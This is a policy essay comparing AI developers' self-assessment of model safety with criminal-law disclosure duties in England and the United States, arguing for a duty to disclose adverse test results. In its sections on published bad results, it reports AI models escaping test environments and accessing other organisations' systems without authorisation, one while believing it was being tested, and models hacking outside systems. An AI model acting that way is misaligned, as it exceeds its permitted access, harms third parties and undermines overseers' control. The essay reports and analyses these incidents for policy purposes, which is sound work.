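David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, is the best-known critic of new rules. CBS News reported his view in the headline *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). When Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for a slower pace of development in September, Sacks replied that they could slow down without anyone's permission. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told them to stop pretending that they needed "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". He objects to pre-release approval and to evaluators he does not consider independent, but he did not argue that developers should be free to hide bad test results. Sacks has an interest in the outcome, since his firm holds stakes in many AI start-ups and in Musk's SpaceX.

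Analysts at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, take more moderate positions than that leaning might suggest. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, wanted AI leaders to "look within for solutions" instead of passing the problem to politicians. By December, in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell was arguing that developers cannot and should not be expected to manage the risks alone, because the industries that use AI must manage them too. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), prefers light rules but supports a legal duty to disclose, calling mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

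Dean Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he opposes a licensing agency because no single body could cover every risk of a general-purpose technology, and because the agency would concentrate too much power. But he also thinks leaving AI entirely alone is unlikely to work.

### Expertise, speed and security

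One argument for self-assessment is that developers have the most expertise. Hatheway (2026) supports independent oversight but writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Developers also have the model for months before anyone else, along with its training history and internal logs. A policy specialist at Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

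The US government has struggled to offer an alternative to self-assessment. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), Ball described the troubles of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. The administration hired a head who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period when officials were most worried about new models' hacking abilities.

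That is a good reason to doubt this administration's capacity, but a weaker one to doubt what a government could do. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that an attacker with little skill could use them to carry out extensive cyberattacks. According to the Civitas Institute, these findings matched the companies' own assessments. This is a reason to trust the developers' results, at least for those two models and that kind of risk. It also shows that a public body can acquire the expertise to check such results.

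Sacks's main practical worry is delay. In August he mocked a proposed regulator as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US driver-licensing offices known for long queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes Sacks's prediction that models would wait in line for testing while China pulled ahead. In June, Ball thought something similar was already happening. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and GPT-5.6 appeared to be limited to a small group of US companies at the government's request. According to Ball, officials had no standard that a company could meet, so they would refuse every request for a general release.

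These objections apply to requiring approval before release. A duty to disclose adverse results need not create a queue, because the developer could publish its test results on the day it releases the model. Disclosure might still slow a company down if lawyers had to review every finding, but that delay would be much shorter than the wait for an agency's permission.

A better argument against detailed disclosure rules is that evaluation science is immature. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is difficult to learn much from test results about a model outside the settings in which it was tested. Stanford's Anka Reuel said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. If a legislature had fixed a list of tests in 2023, it might well have chosen sets of single questions, which would have revealed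 nothing about agents breaking out of a test environment in 2026. Companies would then have had to spend time on obsolete tests and might have treated passing them as proof of safety.

However, a law can require developers to report what they found without telling them which tests to run, as California's SB 53 largely does. And if nobody can yet tell from a test how a model will behave in the world, a company's conclusion that its model is safe deserves less confidence, and readers have more reason to want the underlying results.

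The security argument is that every outsider with deep access adds a way for something to leak or go wrong. An evaluator might hold the model's weights, a version without safeguards, or a list of prompts that defeat them. Testing can also cause harm. Britain's AI Security Institute accidentally launched a cyberattack while testing a frontier model, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. But developers' own tests have caused the same kind of accident, including the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect model weights from theft. Yet it has offered outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, so it presumably thinks the added risk is manageable.

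Critics also object to the cost of audits. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits are a fixed expense which large companies absorb easily and start-ups cannot, while legal liability grows with what a product does. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million a year, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. This would be a strong objection to auditing every AI company, but it is weaker against the existing state laws, which place most of their duties on companies with revenue above $500 million.

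### What keeps self-assessment honest

A defender of self-assessment doesn't have to assume that companies are honest by nature. Under SB 53, outsiders can compare a company's conduct with the commitments in its published safety framework, penalties make false statements expensive, and whistleblower protections make lies harder to keep secret.

That last safeguard helps more when more people know about the hidden result. If 50 employees know and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%, compared with about 10% if only five know. Real employees don't decide independently, since one person's silence encourages others to stay silent, but a company can probably still weaken the safeguard by telling fewer people.

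Staff at AI companies have recently spoken up, though not always in time. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still works on safety at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Both men were warning about the technology in general and did not reveal a concealed test result. Later that month The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those warnings became public only after the hacking they might have prevented.

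Self-assessment also has a precedent in the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. The EU is widely seen as strict with technology companies, yet it apparently considers self-assessment workable for many products. But the GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the EU treats general-purpose AI separately because such AI doesn't fit the product model well, so the precedent offers little support for self-assessment of frontier models.

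### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends a middle position. It describes an evidence dilemma in which lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may expose society to serious harm. It proposes making developers produce the evidence that later policy will need. Companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, would design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies would have the power to verify their claims.

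Outside verification keeps most of what defenders of self-assessment value. The developer still chooses the tests, runs them and judges the outcome, and it can change its methods as the science improves. But it must show its evidence, and its judgement is no longer final. Someone who believes developers know their own models best can still support verification, because checking a result usually takes less knowledge of the model than designing the test.

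Singer and colleagues treat SB 53 as an example of this approach. The law's "trust" half is so far much better developed than its "verify" half, since it doesn't require outside audits or require developers to keep test logs. They call the law a first step and want California to build its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents. Three people who worked on their report have since joined organizations it concerns: one writer went to Anthropic, another went to the California office that receives incident reports, and Ball, who sat on the advisory group, went to OpenAI.

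### Bad results that developers chose to publish

The best evidence for trusting developers is that they publish results that embarrass them. OpenAI published GPT-5.5 Instant's worse scores on hateful content and gore, although SB 53 did not require it to and few people would have noticed if it had left them out.

Anthropic has disclosed more alarming failures. In four cases, Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In one recent case, the model wrongly believed it was in a simulation. These disclosures showed that Anthropic had failed to seal its test environments, and that a model could attack a real target because it mistakenly believed it was being tested. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which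 models reached beyond their environments.

Developers have sometimes acted on bad results at considerable cost to themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to make Mythos generally available because of its hacking abilities. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft took the claimed danger seriously enough to join Anthropic's project to fix the software flaws the model had found, though some people doubted that it was so dangerous. OpenAI likewise cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release.

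These cases are not equally good evidence of candour. A company that announces its model is a dangerously good hacker is also advertising the model's capability. When a model breaks into somebody else's systems, the victim may discover the attack and publicise it, so the developer has reason to disclose it first. The GPT-5.5 Instant scores are stronger evidence because they did not make the model look good and OpenAI could easily have kept them private. However, they were also less serious than the other findings, so OpenAI had less to lose by disclosing them.

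### Developers without goodwill

The main objection is that this candour depends on who runs the company, and Hatheway writes that a safety regime that "depends on which CEO is in charge" is not a safety regime. Amodei, who works in the industry, similarly argues that even one company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. In 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, which shows that a leading developer can decline to publish one. OpenAI has published a good deal, but according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, it did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, perhaps partly because the scope of the EU's reporting rule was unclear.

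Even a good record of publication is weaker evidence than it seems. If a company publishes ten adverse results, outsiders can't tell whether it found ten or a hundred. Publishing the ten is evidence of some willingness to admit faults, but it doesn't show how the company handles a result that would delay an important release.

Sacks replies that self-interest can substitute for goodwill. A developer faces "massive product-liability exposure" if its model enables a damaging cyberattack, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. He argues that after the Hugging Face attack, it was simply good business for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some raw power for reliability. On this argument, even an unscrupulous company would have the same incentive.

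This argument is convincing for faults that customers notice. A business whose coding agent deletes its files will look for another supplier. The argument is less convincing for a test result showing that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, because that ability does not harm ordinary customers and may not come to light until someone uses it. The company would then be held liable only after the damage, which could exceed what it was able to pay. Sacks also conceded to Amodei and Altman, "I don't see what you see in the lab". Customers, insurers and courts can't see it either, so before any harm occurs they can respond only to the results that developers choose to show them.

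## How criminal law makes investigators disclose evidence against their own case

Police and prosecutors face much the same conflict as a company that tests its own product. They build a case from the evidence they gather, but their files also contain whatever would weaken that case. The defendant usually doesn't know what is in those files and so can't easily ask for specific documents.

Judith Ward spent 18 years in an English prison partly because government scientists did not disclose evidence that would have helped her defence. A court convicted her in 1974 of several terrorist murders, including those of 12 people in a coach bombing. The prosecution relied on her confessions, which were unreliable, and on traces of nitroglycerine, an explosive, that the scientists said they had found. The scientists did not tell the defence that their own experiments had shown the test could confuse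 nitroglycerine with other substances, such as dyes in boot polish. The Court of Appeal overturned the convictions in 1992. *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (Fisher, 2025), a review of the disclosure rules for the British government, calls the prosecution's conduct wilful negligence.

### From the officer's notebook to the defence

Ward's case and others like it led Parliament to pass the *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996*, which still governs disclosure in England and Wales. Police officers must also follow a detailed code made under the Act, currently the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 (section 23(1)) Code of Practice* (2020).

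The code starts with the investigation because a prosecutor can't disclose evidence that nobody looked for. Investigators must pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. If a suspect claims to have been in a pub across town, officers should normally ask for the pub's camera footage. They must also promptly record relevant information, which expressly includes negative information, such as several people at the scene saying they saw nothing unusual.

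Officers must then keep any material that may be relevant. The code defines this broadly, as anything with some bearing on the offence, the suspect or the circumstances, unless it is incapable of having any impact on the case. If the defendant goes to prison, police must keep the material at least until the custodial part of the sentence ends.

A disclosure officer examines the relevant material that the prosecution does not rely on at trial, known as "unused material", and lists it on a schedule. Each entry must have enough detail for the prosecutor to judge whether to read the item. The officer may list bulky material in blocks, but must separately describe anything that might help the defence and draw the prosecutor's attention to it. The officer also signs a certificate that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, they have revealed all the relevant material available to them.

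The prosecutor then marks each item on the schedule as disclosable or not. The defence receives the disclosable items and the schedule, apart from sensitive material, so it has a list of what it has not seen. If one entry reads "camera footage, bus depot, 9pm to 11pm" and the defendant says he was at the depot, his lawyer knows what to ask for. If the prosecutor refuses, the lawyer can apply to a judge.

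The *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996* requires prosecutors to disclose material that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" their case or of assisting the accused. The Act originally referred to material that might undermine the case "in the prosecutor's opinion". Under that wording, a prosecutor who sincerely but unreasonably thought a witness's change of story unimportant did not break the rule by withholding it. Parliament replaced that wording with the current objective test from 2005. In a 2021 bribery case, the Court of Appeal added that prosecutors should resolve doubts in favour of the defence.

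The *Attorney General's Guidelines on Disclosure* (2005) state as a "golden rule" that fairness requires full disclosure of material that weakens the prosecution or strengthens the defence. Neutral material, and material that only makes the defendant look worse, does not have to be disclosed.

The duty also continues after the first disclosure. When the defence sets out its case, the disclosure officer must go through the retained material again, because an item that seemed pointless in March may support an alibi that the defendant first mentions in June. According to the CPS's *Disclosure of Material to Third Parties*, the statutory duty ends when the prosecution does, except for material that might make a conviction unsafe. (The CPS, or Crown Prosecution Service, brings most prosecutions in England and Wales.)

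Some material could expose an informant, a surveillance method or a national secret. The disclosure officer lists it on a separate schedule that the defence does not see. But if an item meets the disclosure test, the prosecutor can withhold it only with a judge's permission, on the ground that disclosure would harm the public interest. This protection is called public interest immunity. The judge may let the prosecution black out details, provide a summary, or formally admit the relevant fact. If the defendant's interests outweigh the public interest in secrecy, the prosecution must disclose the material or drop the case.

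Despite this procedure, English law still leaves the most important step, listing material on the schedule, to the investigators. A judge can rule on a disputed item, and a defence lawyer can question an entry on the schedule, but neither is likely to notice an item left off it. In a small case, the code lets the same person serve as investigator and disclosure officer, though it forbids appointing anyone with a likely conflict of interest, such as an officer who is the victim of the alleged crime.

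Expert witnesses have further duties under the Criminal Procedure Rules. An expert must give the court an objective opinion, whoever is paying, and must say so if that opinion changes. The report must describe the range of opinion on a disputed question. The party calling the expert must also disclose anything it knows of that might reasonably be thought capable of undermining the opinion's reliability. The other side can ask for the records of the tests behind the opinion. These rules would have covered the boot-polish experiments in Ward's case.

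### The American test of materiality

The American duty comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, and it is narrower. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder, but said that his companion had done the killing. Brady's lawyer had asked prosecutors for the companion's statements, but they withheld one in which the companion confessed to the killing. The Supreme Court held that withholding favourable evidence after a request violates due process if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, even when prosecutors act in good faith. Brady won only a new hearing on his sentence, because the confession did not clear him of murder.

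*Giglio v. United States* (1972) applied the rule to evidence about a witness's credibility. One prosecutor had promised the key witness that he would not face charges if he testified. The prosecutor who tried the case did not know about the promise and told the jury there had been none. The Court still attributed the promise to the government. Otherwise, a prosecution office could avoid the duty by keeping its lawyers ignorant of one another's deals.

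Under *United States v. Bagley* (1985), evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result, meaning a probability high enough to undermine confidence in the verdict. The defendant does not have to show that an acquittal would have been more likely than not. But the test concerns the likely outcome of the whole trial, whereas the English test concerns what one item is capable of doing.

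In the case behind *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), a gunman killed a woman in a New Orleans supermarket car park and drove off in her car. Police thought he might have left his own car behind, so that evening they wrote down the licence plates of the cars still there. A jury later convicted Curtis Kyles and sentenced him to death. His car was not on the list, which prosecutors did not disclose. The state argued that Kyles could have moved his car by then and that the list might be incomplete.

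Both points were fair, but an English prosecutor would still have to disclose the list because it could help the accused, and could then make the same two points to the jury. Under *Bagley*, the list had to contribute to a reasonable probability of a different verdict, and on its own it might well have failed that test. The Supreme Court held that judges must consider all the withheld items together, and these included inconsistent statements by eyewitnesses and by an informant who may have been the killer. Even then, the justices split five to four over whether the evidence was material. Kyles's later retrials ended without a verdict, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 1998.

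If nine judges with the full trial record can divide so closely, a prosecutor will find it very hard to apply the test before trial. The prosecutor must predict how the evidence will come out and how much difference one more document would make, while already believing the defendant guilty. Even an honest prosecutor will tend to underestimate evidence that helps the defence.

The Court in *Kyles* also held that prosecutors must find out about favourable evidence known to others acting on the government's behalf, including the police. However, the constitutional duty does much less than the English code to preserve evidence. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate clothing that might have identified the man who assaulted a child. The Court held that losing potentially useful evidence does not violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith. Larry Youngblood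 went to prison, and a newer DNA test cleared him in 2000.

Some states have gone further by opening most of the prosecution's file. Texas did so after Michael Morton spent nearly 25 years in prison for the murder of his wife, before DNA testing identified another man. His lawyers had also obtained a transcript in which his mother-in-law told police that the couple's three-year-old son had described the killer and said that his father was not at home. The Michael Morton Act, in force since 2014, requires prosecutors to produce police reports, witness statements and other "material" evidence when the defence asks. They must also disclose, without being asked, anything that tends to negate guilt or reduce the punishment. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals ruled in 2021 that "material" means relevant, so prosecutors responding to a request no longer have to predict whether the evidence would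 change the verdict.

The Texas law also makes both sides acknowledge in writing, before a plea or trial, a list of what the prosecution has handed over. This makes it harder to argue years later about whether the defence received a document. It doesn't help with evidence that police never wrote down or never passed to the prosecutor.

### How well the rules have worked

In July 2017 the inspectorates of the English police and prosecution services published *Making It Fair*, a report on disclosure in ordinary Crown Court cases. They found that police schedules were routinely poor, that officers rarely pointed out material that might help the defence, and that prosecutors failed to challenge bad schedules. As Fisher notes, the inspectors blamed how people applied the Act and found no problem with the Act itself.

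A few months later the trial of Liam Allan, a student facing 12 counts of rape and sexual assault, collapsed. Police had a disk holding 40,000 messages but handed it over only when the court ordered them to. The messages included repeated requests from the complainant for casual sex, and Allan could have faced a 12-year sentence if nobody had found them. A joint review by the police and the CPS blamed error and a lack of challenge, and found no deliberate concealment. Reading the whole disk at ten seconds a message would take about 111 hours, and an officer who already believes the complaint has little reason to expect anything useful.

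The CPS then checked 3,637 live cases of rape and serious sexual offences and stopped 47 (about 1.3%) that had disclosure problems. This figure probably understates disclosure failures, since it leaves out cases where the reviewers also missed the evidence, cases that went ahead after late disclosure, and people already convicted. A parliamentary committee worried in 2018 that official statistics greatly understated how many cases failed because of disclosure errors.

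Disclosure can fail even after investigators find the right document if they describe it poorly. A fraud trial of two company directors collapsed in 2021 because of disclosure failures. Serious Fraud Office staff had identified disclosable items but, according to a later review, had not described them on the schedule well enough for the prosecution's own barristers to recognise them.

Fisher spoke to more than 200 people for his review and concluded that the Act was broadly sound but was not being applied well. Some officers did not know whether the disclosure test was objective or subjective, although Parliament had settled the point nearly two decades earlier. In magistrates' courts, which decide about 95% of criminal cases, police, prosecutors and defence lawyers often failed to comply with the Act. The amount of material had also become unmanageable. The largest case at the Serious Fraud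 Office involved 48 million documents, which would take one person about 74 working years to read at ten seconds each.

Fisher rejected giving the defence everything, which English lawyers call handing over the "keys to the warehouse", as a way to deal with both the bias and the workload. The prosecution would still have to read the material to build its case and remove private information, and the state would often have to pay defence lawyers to read it all again. A defence team with few resources might miss the one document that mattered. He also thought American judges were better equipped to punish anyone who misused what they received. The arguments about workload and expense are strong, but they are weaker as a defence of leaving the choice to investigators, because defence lawyers have more reason to look for helpful documents, even if they miss some.

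The government replied in July 2026 in the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime*. It agreed to state clearly in official guidelines that the test is objective, and to amend the code so that officers may use software to search large collections without reading every item. It accepted that prosecuting authorities should review what went wrong whenever the Court of Appeal quashes a conviction over disclosure. It also accepted that better data were needed, as Fisher had found too little to measure how well the system worked. But it refused to merge the guidance into a single document, and committed only to "exploring" a pilot of closer court supervision for the most complex cases.

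The best-known American figures on concealed evidence come from the National Registry of Exonerations, a research project that records cases in which courts or officials have cleared convicted people. In a 2020 report, Samuel Gross and colleagues examined 2,400 exonerations recorded since 1989. Officials had concealed evidence favourable to the defendant in 44% of them, more than 1,000 cases.

The 44% figure shows that concealment persisted on a large scale long after *Brady* had made it unconstitutional, but it does not measure how often prosecutors conceal evidence, even in wrongful convictions. Finding concealed evidence is one of the main ways to win an exoneration, so such cases are more likely to appear in the registry, while concealment that nobody has discovered does not appear at all. Many of the trials also took place decades ago. One reason concealment persisted may be that prosecutors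 have little to fear personally. They are immune from lawsuits for damages over how they conduct a prosecution, and professional discipline is rare. Morton's prosecutor, who had since become a judge, was an exception. He gave up his law licence and served a few days in jail.

No one has comparable figures for England, so it is unclear whether its lower threshold for disclosure prevents more wrongful convictions than the American one.

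### The Post Office and Horizon

The most damaging disclosure failure in English criminal law involved faults in a computer system. In 1999 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Most branches belonged to self-employed sub-postmasters, whose contracts generally made them responsible for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, many paid it from their savings. The Post Office prosecuted others for theft, fraud or false accounting, usually without involving the police or the CPS, because English law allows private prosecutions. Guildhall Chambers' *The Post Office* (2024) gives an estimate of 736 people prosecuted between 2000 and 2014. A public inquiry later found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

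The case against a sub-postmaster often rested on two claims, that Horizon showed money was missing and that Horizon was reliable. Fujitsu had plenty of evidence against the second claim. Its support staff kept a log of known errors, some of which could make a branch appear to have lost money. Its engineers could also alter a branch's records remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In 2019 a High Court judge found that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust".

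Defendants had little chance of proving this at the time. Since 2000, English courts had presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. Many sub-postmasters who complained about Horizon were told that nobody else had the problem. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch, pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a theft charge. The Post Office also insisted that she not blame Horizon.

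Seema Misra contested the Post Office's accusation that she had stolen about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, and her lawyers asked repeatedly for information about Horizon's faults. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence about the system for the prosecution. In the weeks before the trial in October 2010, Fujitsu and Post Office staff had discussed a newly found bug that made some branches appear to balance when they did not. Notes of their discussion record a concern that news of the bug could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's figures. The Post Office's lawyers received a report on the bug days before the trial began, but Misra's lawyers did not receive it. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

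The Post Office was asking the jury to trust Horizon and the people who vouched for it. A report that the supplier had just found an accounting error in Horizon, and that staff were worried about courts hearing of it, was therefore clearly capable of helping Misra's defence. This was true even though the bug affected a newer version than the one she had used, and a prosecutor might have called it irrelevant for that reason.

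In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had known of bugs and failed to mention them in his evidence, in breach of an expert's duties. Jenkins later told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained those duties to him. On Clarke's advice, the Post Office began weekly calls to gather reports of Horizon problems in one place. Within weeks, Clarke heard that someone had ordered the minutes of a call to be shredded. He warned in writing that the Post Office had a duty to record and keep such information. The temptation to destroy the record remained even after the Post Office had learned of its legal exposure and set up a process to deal with it.

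In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal heard appeals from 42 people whom the Post Office had prosecuted between 2003 and 2013. It quashed the convictions of 39 because a fair trial had been impossible and because prosecuting them at all was an affront to the public conscience. It found that the other three prosecutions had not depended on Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The judges held that when defendants blamed Horizon, the Post Office should have investigated and disclosed what it found. They also held that a prosecutor must not consider whether disclosure in one case would cause trouble in others.

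Courts had overturned 111 convictions by the end of April 2024. In May, Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute, which it had apparently never done on this scale.

The 1996 Act's definition of a prosecutor covers any person or body, so the Post Office was bound by the disclosure test throughout. The system still failed, mainly because the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and its business depended on Horizon. The police code bars the victim of an alleged crime from serving as disclosure officer, but it formally binds only police officers, and other investigators need only have regard to it. The duty to disclose also covers only material that the prosecutor holds or has inspected, so a prosecutor who never asked the supplier, Fujitsu, for its error log could say there was nothing to hand over. The duty to follow lines of inquiry should have closed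 that gap, but it relied on the Post Office wanting to investigate.

Defendants eventually obtained the evidence through a lawsuit. Journalists and campaigners connected cases that the Post Office had treated as isolated, and about 550 sub-postmasters sued together. The Post Office at first resisted giving the known error log to these claimants too. The lawsuit needed outside funding and took years, and it succeeded only after many of the claimants had lost their businesses or served their sentences.

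Fisher proposed that the government consider applying the Act and code to anyone who conducts a criminal investigation. The Home Office accepted the intent of this proposal in July 2026 but made no firm commitment. It said it would keep considering the question as part of a wider look at private prosecutions.

### When the evidence comes from software

American courts have begun to decide whether defendants may see how well a police tool performs. A Florida case shows how hard it can be for defendants to get such evidence under *Brady*. In 2015 undercover officers in Jacksonville bought drugs from a man they did not know and photographed him with a phone. Facial recognition software returned several possible matches, including Willie Lynch. Lynch said that police had the wrong man and wanted to see the other faces. In 2018 an appeal court rejected his claim because he had not shown that those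 faces resembled the dealer closely enough to have changed the result, which he could hardly have done without seeing them.

A New Jersey appeal court avoided this circularity in *State v. Arteaga*. Francisco Arteaga faced a robbery charge after New York police ran an image through facial recognition software for investigators in New Jersey. According to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024), his lawyer asked for the software's name, error rates and source code, the analyst's qualifications, details of the mugshot database, and any changes the analyst had made to the image. The trial judge refused, but Mawla (2023), writing for a three-judge panel, reversed that decision.

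The panel reasoned that the technology was new and that the material bore directly on its reliability. According to the opinion, as quoted by the New Jersey State Bar Foundation, no one could tell "without the discovery" whether the evidence would clear Arteaga or merely be potentially useful. The court therefore did not make him prove that the test results were bad before he could see them. Biometric Update's *Fight over disclosure of FRT used by NJ cops* reports that he was entitled to learn the system's error rate and how it had performed in tests such as those run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

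A general error rate may still be a poor guide to the accuracy of one search. A system that errs once in 1,000 searches of sharp passport photos might err far more often on a dim still from a shop camera. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Arteaga in court, points out that error rates rise sharply for some groups, especially Black women. The analyst's changes to the image, and tests on similar images, may therefore matter more than the manufacturer's best score.

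Prosecutors can also argue that the software only produced a lead. In *State v. Miles*, a New Jersey murder case, an informant knew a man in surveillance footage only by his nickname, "Fat Daddy". Police ran images from social media through facial recognition and got a match with a mugshot of Tybear Miles. The informant then identified the man in the mugshot, and three other people identified Miles in a different video, according to the defence's *Respondent's Supplemental Brief*. The match matters even though the jury would hear from these witnesses, because if the software picks out someone who only looks like the culprit, a witness may well make the same mistake. Miles asked the New Jersey Supreme Court to adopt the reasoning in *Arteaga*. *State v. Tybear Miles*, the court's unanimous opinion by Fasciale (2026), is now the state's leading authority on how much defendants may learn about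 facial recognition.

Disclosing a program's source code can reveal faults that published tests miss. New York City's medical examiner used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, to estimate whether a suspect's DNA was present in a mixture from several people. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the city to give the source code to a defence expert in confidence. The expert found that the program sometimes dropped data from its calculations, which its users would not necessarily have known. The medical examiner defended the tool's results but had already decided to replace it.

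In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court granted similar access to TrueAllele, a commercial DNA program with about 170,000 lines of code. Its developer estimated that reading all of it would take more than eight years. A right to inspect the code is therefore much more useful to a defendant who also gets the developer's test records and can afford an expert.

English police are starting to use AI to search for disclosable evidence, and an error in the software could hide a document that would clear a defendant. Fisher recommended that prosecutors tell the defence which technology they used and how they checked its quality, and that a named officer certify that staff set it up correctly and used it competently. The government agreed in principle to provide more information about the tools, but preferred to rely on each organisation's general assurance process instead of an individual officer's certificate.

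## The case for a duty on developers to disclose results that undermine their claims

When a developer says that its model gives novices no help with biological weapons, governments, customers and people who will never use the model have to rely on that claim. If one of the developer's own studies suggests otherwise, outsiders can't ask for the study because they don't know it exists. Supporters of a disclosure duty therefore argue that developers who make a safety claim should have to disclose any evidence against it that only they hold, without being asked.

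Lawsuits are a poor substitute for a duty to disclose. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a Catch-22 in disputes over AI and other automated systems. Courts often refuse access to a system until the person asking shows why they need it, which they may be unable to show without access. Criminal defendants sought the source code of TrueAllele, a commercial DNA program, in 24 proceedings, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In one of these cases, a California court considered the published validation studies sufficient, although most of that evidence came from the program's developer, who had a financial interest in the program. The New Jersey court that granted access in 2021 noted that the developer had written six of the seven studies before it. The studies may be sound, but they cannot show whether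 he had other, unpublished results.

### Who has proposed reporting duties

Most proposals for AI would require developers to report particular events or capabilities, regardless of what they have claimed about their models. President Biden's 2023 order made companies disclose findings from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. But as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, the order did not require companies to run specific evaluations or report that a particular capability had emerged.

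*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, other companies and outside experts. Officials could then ask for more tests, and rival developers could check their own models for the same problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, also favoured disclosure. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, this might include internal red-teaming results and other safety findings, along with a public registry of AI incidents like those in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

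Such registries are a form of adverse event reporting, in which companies, professionals or members of the public tell a central body when a product causes harm or nearly does. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for applying this to AI. Regulators know much less than developers, and many failures appear only when people use a model in ways that nobody tested. One doctor who sees a strange reaction to a drug learns little, but a regulator who receives 40 similar reports may have found a side effect. Gailmard and colleagues would require reports only for narrowly defined, severe events at first, and take voluntary reports of lesser harms.

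Their system covers products already in use, so it would miss a bad laboratory result about an unreleased model. England's "duty of candour" has a similar limit. Since 2014 it has required hospitals to tell patients about incidents in their care that caused significant harm, but it does not require them to disclose an internal study showing that a treatment might be dangerous. A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists comes closer to covering test results. Its reporting hub would accept reports of "hazards" (situations likely to cause harm), including dangerous capabilities.

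The American bill closest to such a duty is still the AI Incident Reporting Act, H.R. 9477, which would require developers to report dangerous capabilities within seven days. It also covers near misses that a developer's safeguards did nothing to prevent. If a model gave someone usable instructions for an attack, and the attack failed only because that person was incompetent, the developer would have to report it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, argued in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* that it would give government a reliable view of dangerous capabilities "without dictating how companies innovate".

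Some developers also want a disclosure law. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their models for four categories of severe risk, publish a summary of the results, and issue a risk report at least every six months. By October, the company was showing members of Congress a draft bill that would require developers to be transparent about their findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

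A duty modelled on criminal disclosure would define adverse results by the developer's claims instead of by a list of events. A model with middling hacking skills might not meet any bill's definition of a dangerous capability, but a test showing those skills would still be an adverse result if the developer had said the model could not hack at all.

### What would trigger the duty

Under the English disclosure test, a developer would have to disclose any result that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining one of its safety claims. A sincere but unreasonable belief that the result was noise would not excuse withholding it. The developer could still argue that the result meant little, but only after others had seen it.

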